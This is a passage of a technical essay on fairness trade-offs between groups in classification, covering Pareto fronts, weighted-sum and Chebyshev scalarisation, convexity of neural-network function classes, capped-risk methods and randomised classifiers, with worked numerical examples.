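| weights | h(0) | h(1) | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.1800 | 0.2200 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.1828 | 0.1956 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.1956 | 0.1828 |
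| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.2200 | 0.1800 |

Under cross-entropy, equal weights give the same predictions, 0.25 and 0.75. Each group's risk is then about 0.562, of which 0.544 is noise.

A Pareto-optimal classifier has to make the same trade-off between the groups at every x. Suppose a developer predicts 0.25 at x = 0, which is optimal when the groups have equal weight, and 0.6 at x = 1, which is optimal when group 1 has all the weight. The risks are 0.1819 for group 1 and 0.2156 for group 2. Predicting 0.21 and 0.68 instead would lower both, to 0.1817 and 0.1998. With the original predictions, the developer gives up some of group 1's accuracy at x = 0, where group 2 gains little, but none at x = 1, where group 2 would gain a lot.

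A developer can also use the formula to build a classifier by estimating the probability of each group and of each outcome given x. The same estimates work for any weights without training again. Martinez and colleagues compared this with training one classifier directly on the weighted loss. They predicted deaths in intensive care and searched for the weights that do best for the worst-off group. That group's accuracy was 72.6% with direct training and 70.7% with the formula, each with a spread of about two points. They warn that separate estimates split the data, which could hurt a group with few cases.

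### When there is nothing to trade off

The formula shows why the Pareto front shrinks to a single point in two cases. If group membership doesn't help predict the label once x is known, the formula averages identical numbers, and the weights make no difference. In the example, if group 2's rates were also 0.2 and 0.6, every choice of weights would give h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.6. If instead x reveals the group, only one group contributes to the formula at each x, and its weight cancels. If x = 0 occurred only in group 1 and x = 1 only in group 2, the predictions would be h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.8 for any positive weights.

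Martinez and colleagues state these two cases separately, but both can occur in the same problem. The front is a single point exactly when, at every x, the groups that occur there have the same outcome rate. Some values of x may occur in only one group, while others occur in several groups with the same rate.

When every group has the same outcome rate at each x, the unrestricted class has no trade-off between groups, but a restricted class can have one. Suppose that the outcome rate is 0.1 at x = 0, 0.2 at x = 1 and 0.9 at x = 2 in every group, that group 1 has only the values 0 and 1, and that group 2 has only 1 and 2. An unrestricted predictor can match all three rates. A linear model with an intercept cannot, because the line that matches group 1's rates predicts 0.3 at x = 2, and the line that matches group 2's rates predicts −0.5 at x = 0. Some of the conflict between groups in a restricted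 class can therefore come from the class itself, and a richer model would remove that part.

### Do neural networks qualify?

Martinez and colleagues count deep neural networks among their convex classes because of the universal approximation theorem, which states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The average of two networks' predictions is such a function, so some network reproduces it almost exactly.

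But the theorem does not limit the size of that network. The argument is sound if the class contains networks of every size. For networks with one hidden layer, it doesn't need the theorem, because placing two networks side by side, halving their final weights and adding their outputs gives exactly the average of the two. If a final step turns the output into a probability, the same construction averages the scores before that step, which is enough under cross-entropy.

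The argument fails when developers fix the architecture before training, as they usually do. For example, a network with one input and a single hidden layer of N ReLU units, which use the activation max(0, z), has at most N kinks because each unit adds at most one. If two such networks have N kinks each, all in different places, their average has 2N kinks, so no network with N hidden units can produce it.

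Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the functions a fixed architecture of any depth can produce form a convex set only if the activation is a polynomial. None of the common activations is a polynomial. The proof considers functions in the set that can be averaged with every other member, in any proportions, without leaving the set. The number of linearly independent functions of this kind cannot exceed the number of parameters. If the set is convex, every member is of this kind, so the set contains only finitely many linearly independent functions. But shifting a network's input produces infinitely many unless the activation is a polynomial.

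They also prove that the set is not even approximately convex. For any distance ε, however large, some average of networks is further than ε from every network of that size, unless the architecture can already approximate every continuous function. This is less of a problem for classification. The theorem allows arbitrarily large outputs, and multiplying the networks by a constant multiplies the gap by the same constant. A classifier's predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot grow in this way.

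The side-by-side construction also limits how far the front can depart from convexity. With one hidden layer, a linear output and squared error, for any point on the segment between the risk vectors of two networks of width N, some network of width 2N does at least as well for every group. A dent in the front at width N is therefore no deeper than the improvement from doubling the width.

Averaging parameters does not establish the convexity condition for neural networks either, because the group risks are generally not convex in the parameters. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function. If the group risks were convex in the parameters, averaging the parameters over all orderings of the hidden units would give a network at least as good as the original for every group. But all hidden units in the averaged network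 are identical, so a network with a single hidden unit can compute the same function. Convexity would therefore imply that a wide layer is never better than one unit, which is generally false.

In a network without activation functions, the output is a matrix times the input. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) describes the functions such a network can represent as the matrices of bounded rank. The average of two matrices in this set can fall outside it. For example, if the narrowest layer has one unit, the matrices have rank at most 1, but the average of the matrix that keeps only the first coordinate and the one that keeps only the second has rank 2. Some proofs that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front are also about these networks.

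*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) studies tanh networks with one hidden layer of n units, none of them redundant. The functions these networks compute form a smooth curved surface, which has exactly n + 1 separate pieces when the input and output are single numbers. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can flip signs so that every unit's input weight is positive, and each output weight is then either positive or negative. The number of positive output weights can't change without some weight passing through zero, which would make a unit redundant. This number ranges from 0 to n, so it has n + 1 possible values, matching the number of pieces. A convex set has only one piece, so these functions do not form a convex set.

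### Networks with no best parameters

Like logistic regression on separable data, a fixed-size network can lack a minimiser. Two ReLU units can represent the function n·max(0, x) − n·max(0, x − 1/n), which is 0 for negative x and 1 beyond x = 1/n, so it approaches a step as n grows. If the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, increasing n always lowers the squared error, but no ReLU network is exactly a step.

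Petersen and colleagues prove that this happens with all the common activations when distance is measured by average error. When no best network exists, any sequence of networks whose error approaches the lowest possible value must have weights that grow without limit. When distance is measured by the largest error at any input, which is stricter, they prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer contain their limits, and they conjecture the same for deeper ones. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) disproves the conjecture. It constructs networks with two or more inputs and two hidden layers, of four and six units, that converge to a continuous function no network of that size can compute.

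For group risks, this means that some weights may have no solution and that U may not be closed. The results on limits and on rounds of weights require U to be closed. Bounding the parameters solves this part of the problem but does not help with convexity. Petersen and colleagues show that a fixed architecture with bounded parameters produces a compact set of functions, so under squared error every choice of weights has a minimiser.

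### What width can restore

The most encouraging results concern wide networks on a fixed training set. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) builds on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen about ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is active on some training cases and zero on the rest. For a given pattern of active cases, the unit's output is linear in its weights, so one can list the possible patterns and optimise over all of them at once. The resulting problem is convex, and its optimal value matches that of the original training problem once the hidden layer passes a threshold width. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) gives a threshold of at most four units when each input is a single number.

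The same idea shows that these networks can satisfy the convexity condition on the training data. With n training cases, the training risks depend on the network only through its n scores, which form a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the developer caps the total size of the network's weights, counting for each hidden unit the length of its input weights times the size of its output weight. The points that networks of any width can reach under the cap are exactly the weighted averages of points that single units can reach, so they form a convex set. By a theorem of Carathéodory, any such average needs at most n + 1 of those points, so a network with n + 1 hidden units can reach the whole set. If the loss is also convex in the score, every Pareto-optimal network minimizes some weighted sum of the groups' training risks.

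With 50,000 training cases, the argument requires 50,001 hidden units, although the width actually needed may be much smaller. The guarantee also applies only to the best network for each set of weights, which ordinary gradient descent may not find.

A network with enough capacity may have no trade-off between group risks on the training data, even if the groups' true risks conflict. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) notes that if a network trained on several tasks is wide enough to fit all of them, the Pareto front is a single point that any weights reach. Groups that share one classifier are in a similar position, because a network that fits every training label gives every group a training risk of zero. Such a fit is impossible if people with identical features have different outcomes.

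A third line of work studies convexity in the parameters as network width grows. In *Asymptotic convexity of wide and shallow neural networks*, Borkar (2025) treats the output of a simple model with one hidden layer as a function of its parameters. As the layer gets wider, the region above this function's graph approaches the region above the graph of a convex function. Borkar suggests that training an infinitely wide network is therefore a convex problem. The result holds in the limit and does not guarantee convexity at any finite width.

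Evidence from trained networks is limited and mixed. *PINNverse* (2025), which covers networks trained to satisfy physical equations, states that their Pareto fronts typically have both convex and concave sections. The objectives include fitting noisy data and obeying an equation, which may conflict differently than two groups' risks do. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained networks to edit other networks. In an experiment on reducing bias with US census data, it compared weighted sums with Exact Pareto Optimal Search, which does not assume convexity. The two methods gave qualitatively similar fronts, although weighted sums needed more runs to cover theirs. This suggests that non-convexity did little harm there, but the experiment used one data set and compared the methods on unseen data, where neither guarantees Pareto-optimal results.

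Han and colleagues leave models with more parameters than the data can determine as an open problem, because strict convexity may fail and the usual ways of bounding a model's complexity no longer work. For a network of ordinary size, no general theorem currently guarantees that every Pareto-optimal classifier minimizes some weighted sum of group risks, and the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee it either.

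## Classifiers that no weights select when the risks are not convex

The logistic regression example with squared error showed that a classifier can be Pareto-optimal without minimising the weighted sum for any weights. This can happen with only three classifiers, and most people may prefer the one that no weights select.

### A middle classifier without weights

Suppose a developer must pick one of three classifiers and use it for everyone. Their error rates for groups 1 and 2 are

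A = (0.10, 0.40), D = (0.28, 0.28) and C = (0.40, 0.10).

A and C come from the earlier example of a front with corners, and D replaces B, which had a risk of 0.20 for both groups. None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal. Their weighted sums are

- A: 0.4 − 0.3μ_1
- D: 0.28
- C: 0.1 + 0.3μ_1

A's weighted risk is at most 0.25 when μ_1 is at least 1/2, and C's is at most 0.25 when μ_1 is at most 1/2. D's weighted risk is always 0.28, so no weights select it.

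Compared with D, A lowers group 1's risk by 0.18 and raises group 2's by 0.12, so D beats A only if group 2's risk has at least 1.5 times the weight of group 1's. By symmetry, D beats C only if group 1's risk has at least 1.5 times the weight of group 2's. No weights meet both conditions, so no weighted sum selects D.

D is still the minimax classifier, with a worst group risk of 0.28 against 0.40 for the other two, and its risk is the same for both groups. It is also properly Pareto-optimal, since switching to another classifier lowers one group's risk by at most 1.5 times as much as it raises the other's. By Geoffrion's theorem, some positive weights would therefore select D if the upper risk set U were convex. But U contains A and C without containing their midpoint (0.25, 0.25), because none of the three classifiers has risks that low for both groups. If D's risks were 0.25 or lower,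 equal weights would select it.

A and C are supported because each solves the weighted-sum problem for some nonnegative weights. A Pareto-optimal classifier that solves it for no such weights, like D, is unsupported. The sets of weights that Bachtler studies are [1/2, 1] for A, [0, 1/2] for C, and the empty set for D.

Any classifier that minimizes a positively weighted sum of the group risks is still Pareto-optimal, because the proof does not require convexity. A developer who sweeps the weights here gets C, then A, and both are good classifiers.

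Weighted sums can always find the ends of the front. Bachtler proves, for any class, that a classifier is supported if it has the lowest risk for one group, with ties broken by a second group's risk, then a third's, and so on. With two groups, weighted sums can therefore miss only the classifiers between the two ends. If the whole front is concave, they find only the ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) tried 100 random weightings on an artificial problem with a concave front, and none found a solution in the middle of the front.

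### How a narrow shared layer creates dents

Dents often appear where a front consists of several pieces. With two groups, suppose each of two families of classifiers has its own convex front, and the two curves cross. The overall front follows whichever curve is lower, so it has a corner at the crossing that points away from the origin. No straight line can touch that corner from below. De Weer and colleagues find fronts in structural design that are made up of segments from different local optima. In one of their problems, a dominant segment ends abruptly and leaves a gap in the front.

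In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues work out exactly how the pieces arise in a simple neural network. In multi-task learning, one model makes several predictions about the same case, so their objectives are the losses on different tasks rather than on different groups of people.

The network has no activation functions. A shared layer maps the inputs to q numbers, and each of the k tasks has its own final layer, or head, which combines those numbers into a prediction. The loss is squared error. If q is at least k, the shared layer can represent every task's best linear prediction at once, so the Pareto front is a single point. If q is smaller, lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

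Suppose q = 1, so the shared layer outputs one number for each training case. Let s be the vector of these numbers and y_i the vector of task i's best linear predictions for the same cases, both scaled to length 1. Each task's head multiplies s by a constant. With the best constant, task i's excess loss (its loss above the lowest it could have alone) is 1 − c_i², where c_i is the inner product of y_i and s, or loosely their correlation.

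As s varies, the vector (c_1, ..., c_k) covers the surface of an ellipsoid, which encloses a convex region. But the loss depends only on the squares, because a head can multiply by a negative constant as well as a positive one. Squaring maps the parts of the ellipsoid with different signs into the same region. Flipping every sign at once doesn't change the squares, so 2^(k−1) distinct sign patterns remain. The attainable set is a union of that many surfaces, four for three tasks and 512 for ten.

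A supporting plane at a point where two surfaces cross would have to be tangent to both, so none exists if they slope differently there. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement".

Suppose there are three tasks and each pair has a correlation of −0.2. Some s has a correlation of 0.6 with two of the tasks and −0.6 with the third, so every task has an excess loss of 0.64. This balanced solution is Pareto-optimal, and three surfaces meet there because any of the three tasks could have the negative sign. Other choices of s favour one task and give excess losses of (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). For any weights, some task has a weight of at least 1/3, and the choice that favours this task has a weighted sum of at most 0.8 − 0.6/3 = 0.6. The balanced solution always has a weighted sum of 0.64, so no weights select it, as with D.

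(Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with correlations of about −0.44, and they describe the meeting point of the three surfaces as Pareto-optimal there too. With the numbers they give, it isn't. Its excess losses are about 0.78 for each task, while another choice of s gives 0.04, 0.76 and 0.76. Their theorems do not depend on the illustration.)

### When weights reach the whole front

For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove that weights recover the whole front if one can flip the signs of some of the lists y_i so that no two of them have a negative correlation. The front then lies on a single surface. Such a choice of signs always exists for two tasks, because flipping one list makes a negative correlation positive. None exists for the three tasks above. All three correlations are negative, and flipping one list changes the sign of two of them, so the number of negative correlations stays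 odd.

They also prove the converse, that if the test fails, some points on the front are not selected by any weights. With more than three tasks, the converse assumes that the front is connected and that the surfaces cross somewhere other than at the front's edge.

For q = k − 1, the same test applies to the entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix. The three tasks in the example pass it because all the entries of their inverse matrix are positive. Minimizing a weighted sum therefore misses the balanced compromise when the shared layer has width 1 and recovers every Pareto-optimal solution at width 2, while at width 3 there is only one point to find.

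If the lists y_i are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, Hu and colleagues calculate that the condition holds with probability 2^(−O(k²)) for q = 1, so the exponent grows with the square of the number of tasks, k. The square appears because k tasks form k(k−1)/2 pairs, as a rough count shows. If the sign of each pair's correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of passing would be 1/2 for three tasks, 1/8 for four and about 1 in 33,000 for seven. Real tasks probably pass more often than this, since developers tend to combine related ones. Hu and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks the condition with about k² comparisons.

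They then tried a case that fails the test. The SARCOS data set records the movements of a robot arm, and the model predicts the torque at three of its joints from the positions, velocities and accelerations. With q = 1, they drew 100,000 random weightings and computed the exact minimiser for each, so poor training cannot explain the result. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, and left a large area in the centre empty. A solution in the centre predicts all three torques moderately well, while those near the corners predict one or two of them poorly.

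Two special optimisers did reach the centre: the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) and MGDA-UB, a variant that needs less computation. At each step, MGDA looks for a change that lowers every loss at once, and it stops when there is none. However, when Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 random starting points for each optimiser, they excluded 102 MGDA runs and 60 MGDA-UB runs because the error on some joint exceeded 1. None of the excluded runs can have been Pareto-optimal, because the data were standardised and a head that always predicts the average torque therefore has an error of 1.

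The result does not carry over directly to groups. In Hu and colleagues' setting, all tasks have the same inputs, and each has its own labels and head. Groups consist of different people and usually share one output. If several groups share one linear predictor, their squared-error risks are convex, and weighted sums of those risks recover the whole front. The closest parallel is a model with a narrow shared layer and a separate head for each group. The inputs still differ between groups in that model, and the analysis covers this only under a restrictive assumption about the input covariances. It also does not cover widths between 1 and k − 1 or networks with activation functions.

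### The dispute over weighted sums in multi-task learning

Hu and colleagues joined a debate about special optimisers that adjust each task's influence during training, often by comparing the tasks' gradients. Researchers who proposed these optimisers claimed that they beat a fixed weighted sum, but two large studies in 2022 found no such advantage.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task the same weight and took ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early. They compared this with the special optimisers on problems including reading two overlapping digits, recognising 40 attributes of a face and controlling a simulated robot in 50 tasks. No special optimiser was consistently better, and most were slower. One took about 35 times as long per pass through the face data. On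 the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and three of its rivals took more than a week.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained a network to translate English into French and Chinese, keeping it small so that the two tasks would interfere. Nine mixtures of the training data, each with six learning rates, gave 54 models, and the best formed a front. Every special optimiser reached that front, but none went beyond it. On street scenes, where the network had to label objects and estimate depth, the special optimisers did clearly worse than tuned weights.

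Xin and colleagues asked whether non-convexity might keep weighted sums from reaching the whole Pareto front. Hu and colleagues answer that it does, even in a linear network, but they don't mean to refute the 2022 experiments. The two sets of results are easy to reconcile.

Many of the benchmarks have only two tasks, including the digits, the street scenes and each of the translation experiments. In Hu and colleagues' theory, two tasks never cause a problem at q = 1, the only width at which they compete. The benchmarks with many tasks rank methods by their average performance, which is itself a weighted sum with equal weights. If the benchmark averages the same losses that training minimises, an unsupported solution can't come first, just as D, with an average of 0.28, loses to A and C, so the benchmark can't detect what weighted sums miss. Capacity also matters, because without the precautions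 against overfitting, the plain sum and most of its rivals quickly drove the training loss of all 40 face tasks towards its minimum, which leaves little to trade off on the training data. Finally, Xin and colleagues traced their front with weighted sums and showed that the other optimisers found nothing beyond it, but solutions beyond it may still exist.

Later work has mostly added to the practical case for weighted sums. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, included problems with one task and several sources of data, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, which are closer to groups than separate tasks are. Equal weights were rarely the best choice, even when the goal was the best average. Weights that did well for a small model often did well for larger models of the same family, which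 reduces the computation needed to search for them, though a full grid still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They again measured success by the average. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a front but match or beat the special optimisers in large experiments. It focuses mainly on finding good weights in a single training run. None of these studies measures how much of the true front weighted sums miss in a network with activation functions, where the true front is unknown.

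### Minimising the largest weighted excess risk

Other ways of turning k risks into one number can reach D. The best known is Chebyshev scalarisation, which many papers spell Tchebycheff. For each group, let z_a be the lowest risk that any classifier in the class gives that group, or a number slightly below it. The excess risk of h for group a is r_a(h) − z_a. The method is to

minimise, over all h in H, the largest of μ_1(r_1(h) − z_1), ..., μ_k(r_k(h) − z_k).

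In the example, z_1 and z_2 are both 0.10.

| classifier | excess risks | largest weighted excess, weights (0.5, 0.5) | largest weighted excess, weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.30) | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| D | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| C | (0.30, 0) | 0.150 | 0.210 |

Equal weights select D, and so does any μ_1 between 0.375 and 0.625. A wins above that range and C below it.

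Minimizing the largest weighted excess risk can recover every Pareto-optimal h*, whatever the shape of the front. If z_a is slightly below the lowest risk for group a, every excess risk r_a(h*) − z_a is positive, and we can choose each weight μ_a in proportion to 1/(r_a(h*) − z_a). All the weighted excess risks of h* are then equal. A classifier whose largest weighted excess risk was smaller would have a lower risk than h* for every group, which is impossible because h* is Pareto-optimal.

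A weighted sum selects h* only if some line through r* has no attainable risk vector below it, and no such line exists when r* lies in a dent. Chebyshev scalarisation requires only that a box with its upper corner at r* contains nothing better. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains this using level curves, the sets of points with equal scores. The level curves of a weighted sum are straight and cannot touch a dent, but those of Chebyshev scalarisation have a sharp corner that can touch a front of any shape. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) describes a general version, named after Pascoletti and Serafini, which replaces the half-space under the line with a narrower cone.

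The logistic regression with squared error and one coefficient θ shows this on a continuous front. At θ = 1 its risks are 0.0723 for group 1 and 0.9074 for group 2, and each group's lowest risk is essentially 0. As θ rises, group 1's risk falls and group 2's rises, so the largest weighted excess is smallest where the two groups' weighted excesses are equal. Chebyshev weights of about 0.926 for group 1 and 0.074 for group 2 make them equal at θ = 1 and therefore select it.

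These weights fix the proportions of the excess risks and are not exchange rates. With weights of 0.926 and 0.074, the developer accepts an excess risk for group 2 that is 12.5 times group 1's.

*On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) explains why to use excess risks instead of raw risks. If one objective has a much higher unavoidable error than another, a sum or maximum of raw risks does not measure the additional error caused by compromising. In the earlier variant of the running example, with outcome rates of 0.2 and 0.4, minimising the larger raw risk gives p = 0.4, the best prediction for group 2 alone. Minimising the larger excess risk with equal weights gives p = 0.3, where each group has an excess risk of 0.01. A Rawlsian would still choose p = 0.4, because it minimises the larger raw risk.

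### What Chebyshev scalarisation costs

A solution to the Chebyshev problem may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose the developer also has a classifier E = (0.28, 0.20), which dominates D. With equal weights, D and E both have a largest weighted excess of 0.09, because group 1 has the larger excess under both and E's lower risk for group 2 doesn't change the maximum. A solver may return either. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it solves the Chebyshev problem for some weights. If it is the only solution for those weights, it is Pareto-optimal. As with the earlier rounds of weights, a second round breaks ties by choosing the solution with the lowest unweighted sum of risks, which is E here.

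The maximum is also hard to minimize because it has a kink where two groups' weighted excess risks are equal. The best classifier often sits at this kink, and there gradient descent keeps switching between lowering one group's risk and lowering the other's. According to Lin, Zhang and colleagues, when the risks are convex, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a smooth objective. For ε = 0.001, that is a million steps instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

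They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

τ log(e^(μ_1(r_1 − z_1)/τ) + ... + e^(μ_k(r_k − z_k)/τ)),

where a small τ stays close to the maximum. Every group's risk affects this number, so with positive weights a minimiser is always Pareto-optimal, and E beats D. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows the same advantage in reinforcement learning, where under certain conditions the smooth version finds every Pareto-optimal policy and leaves out the merely weakly optimal ones.

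But τ has to be small enough for the formula to select D. With equal weights and τ = 0.1, D scores 0.159 and A and C each score 0.170, so the formula selects D. With τ = 0.3, D scores 0.298 and the other two score 0.292, so it no longer does. As τ grows, the formula behaves more like a weighted sum and stops selecting classifiers in the dent.

Both versions also require knowing the lowest possible risk for each group, which can mean training k extra models. As with weighted sums, the guarantees hold only for exact minimisers.

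### Accuracy against a fairness measure

Wei and Niethammer applied this method to fair classification in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2021, first posted in 2020). They point out that most methods that intervene during training minimise error + λ × unfairness. This is a weighted sum of two objectives, so minimising it can miss Pareto-optimal classifiers when the front is not convex. For neural networks, Wei and Niethammer recommend Chebyshev scalarisation instead.

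They say it involves no extra computation. This is true of each training step, but if the kink slows training, more steps are needed. They also warn that evenly spaced weights tend to produce clumps of similar classifiers, so they space the weights evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Wei and Niethammer's two objectives are the overall risk and a measure of unfairness, such as how strongly the predictions depend on a person's group. Using these objectives instead of the group risks can change whether a weighted sum selects a classifier. Suppose that the groups are equally large and that unfairness is the gap between their error rates, a simpler measure than the ones Wei and Niethammer use. A and C have an average error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.30, and D has an average error of 0.28 and no gap. Minimising error + λ × gap selects D for every λ above 0.1. With λ = 1/2, the sum equals the larger of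 the two group risks, so minimising it gives the minimax classifier.

So D is supported when the objectives are the average and the gap, but not when they are the two group risks. However, a heavy penalty on the gap can select a dominated classifier. For example, λ = 1 selects D over a classifier with risks (0.10, 0.28), although the alternative is far better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. A front of accuracy and fairness is therefore different from a front of group risks, and a convexity theorem for one does not carry over to the other.

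### Capping the other groups' risks

The other standard method minimises one group's risk subject to upper limits on the rest. Optimisers call it the ε-constraint method. For the three classifiers, minimise group 2's risk subject to r_1 ≤ c:

| cap c on group 1's risk | classifier selected |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none meets the cap |
| 0.10 to just under 0.28 | A |
| 0.28 to just under 0.40 | D |
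| 0.40 or more | C |

Minimizing one group's risk while capping the risks of the others can recover every Pareto-optimal classifier h*, with no assumption about convexity. If each cap equals the risk that h* gives that group, then h* solves the capped problem, because a classifier that met all the caps and had a lower risk for the remaining group would dominate h*.

Caps are easier to discuss than weights. A hospital board can more easily debate whether a 30% error rate for group 1 is tolerable than whether a weight of 0.4 is appropriate. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) makes a similar point about business decisions, where people often find it easier to state a target level for each objective than an abstract weight.

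De Weer and colleagues warn that a cap may be impossible to meet, and that caps too loose to matter make the solutions cluster. In the table, no classifier meets c = 0.05, and every cap from 0.40 upwards returns C. The classifier returned may again be only weakly Pareto-optimal. If E is available and the developer minimises group 1's risk subject to r_2 ≤ 0.30, D and E tie at 0.28. With k groups there are k − 1 caps to choose, so trying ten values for each takes 10 runs for two groups and ten million for eight.

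Lin, Zhen and colleagues instead divide the space of loss vectors into sectors, each with its own balance between the objectives, and look for a Pareto-optimal solution inside each sector. Ten runs of this method found solutions spread along the whole concave front, including the middle, which 100 random weightings had missed.

Software that enforces a cap through a penalty can miss the right classifier. It commonly minimises r_2 + λ(r_1 − c), which for a fixed λ is a weighted sum again, since c only adds a constant. With c = 0.30, the right classifier is D, but D beats A only if λ is at most 2/3 and beats C only if λ is at least 3/2, so no λ selects it. Algorithms that adjust λ as they run don't settle on D either. They raise λ while the cap is violated, which eventually brings them to A, then lower it because A is well within the cap, which brings them back to C.

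## How randomised classifiers restore convexity

No weights select D, but D is Pareto-optimal only because the developer has to use one classifier for everyone. A developer who can choose between classifiers at random can achieve lower risk than D for both groups.

### Tossing a coin between two classifiers

Suppose a developer uses classifier h' with probability λ and h'' with probability 1 − λ, and the coin is independent of the cases. Group a's risk is then

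λ r_a(h') + (1 − λ) r_a(h'').

Randomising between two classifiers with the same probabilities for every group gives a risk vector that is exactly the weighted average of theirs. This holds for any loss and any classifier class. Averaging the classifiers' predictions instead guarantees only that each group's risk is no higher than this average, and only if the loss is convex. Randomising among three or more classifiers produces all the other weighted averages, so the attainable risk set expands to its convex hull and the upper risk set becomes convex too.

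Choosing between A = (0.10, 0.40) and C = (0.40, 0.10) with a fair coin gives each group a risk of 0.25, which is lower than the 0.28 each has under D = (0.28, 0.28). Using A with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and C otherwise, also gives a risk vector that dominates D's.

So randomisation makes D and every other unsupported classifier inefficient, rather than supplying weights for them. If no mixture were strictly better for all groups than a given unsupported classifier, that classifier would be weakly Pareto-optimal in a class whose upper risk set is convex. The supporting-hyperplane argument would then give it nonnegative weights. Those weights would also work in the original class, so the classifier would be supported, which is a contradiction.

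The weighted sum of a mixture is the average of its members' weighted sums, so it cannot be lower than the best member's. A sweep over weights therefore still returns only A and C. The developer fills in the rest of the front by mixing classifiers that tie. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of the two tie. By Carathéodory's theorem, a Pareto-optimal mixture never needs more classifiers than there are groups.

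The risk vector is the same whether the developer tosses the coin once for the whole population or separately for each person, because risk is an expected loss. The groups' actual error rates can differ, though. With one toss, they will be either (0.10, 0.40) or (0.40, 0.10), so one group will do worse than under D. With separate tosses, both groups' error rates in a large population will be close to 0.25. Anyone who cares about actual error rates therefore has a good reason to prefer D to the single toss.

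### Zero-one error

Under zero-one error, the right-or-wrong loss, a classifier can use a different coin for each input. Suppose that the features x take finitely many values, and let h(x) be the probability that the classifier predicts 1 at x. For a member of group a, predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p(1|x,a) and predicting 0 is wrong with probability p(1|x,a). The expected error at x is therefore

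h(x)(1 − p(1|x,a)) + (1 − h(x)) p(1|x,a) = p(1|x,a) − h(x)(2p(1|x,a) − 1),

and averaging over the group gives

r_a(h) = (outcome rate in group a) − the sum over x of h(x) p(x|a)(2p(1|x,a) − 1).

Liang and colleagues use the fact that each group's risk is linear in h to prove that, with two groups, the attainable risk set is a closed convex polygon. A classifier assigns each input x a number h(x) between 0 and 1, so with n inputs the classifiers form an n-dimensional cube. A linear map followed by a shift turns this cube into a polygon, the convex hull of the images of the cube's 2^n corners, which are the deterministic classifiers. The proof works for any loss on two decisions, including one that counts a missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm. It also works for a restricted class, such as linear classifiers, if the developer may randomise over its members. With more than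 two groups, the same argument gives a polytope.

Because the set is a polytope, positive weights recover every Pareto-optimal vector. The formula for r_a(h) also yields the solutions. The weighted sum of the group risks is a constant minus the sum over x of h(x)S(x), where

S(x) = the sum over a of μ_a p(x|a)(2p(1|x,a) − 1).

A classifier minimises the weighted sum of group risks by predicting 1 where S(x) is positive and 0 where it is negative. Where S(x) is zero, any h(x) is optimal, so an optimal classifier can randomise only at these inputs. Equivalently, the classifier predicts 1 where the best predictor under squared error, for the same weights, exceeds one half.

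Some trade-offs that exist under squared error disappear under zero-one error, because groups then conflict only at inputs where their outcome rates lie on opposite sides of one half. In the earlier table with a binary feature x, both groups' outcome rates are below one half at x = 0 and above it at x = 1. The same classifier is therefore best for both groups, with an error of 0.25 for each, whereas squared error gave a whole Pareto front.

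### A medical test with three results

Suppose a hospital predicts whether a patient has a disease from a test result that is low, medium or high, without using the patient's group. The last two columns give p(x|a)(2p(1|x,a) − 1), the amount by which group a's risk falls if the hospital predicts 1 instead of 0 for that result.

| result | share of group 1 | disease rate in group 1 | share of group 2 | disease rate in group 2 | fall in r_1 | fall in r_2 |
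|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| medium | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| high | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

For the low result, S = 0.04μ_1 − 0.16μ_2, which is positive when μ_1 is above 0.8. For the medium result, S is positive when μ_1 is above 2/3, and for the high result, S is always positive.

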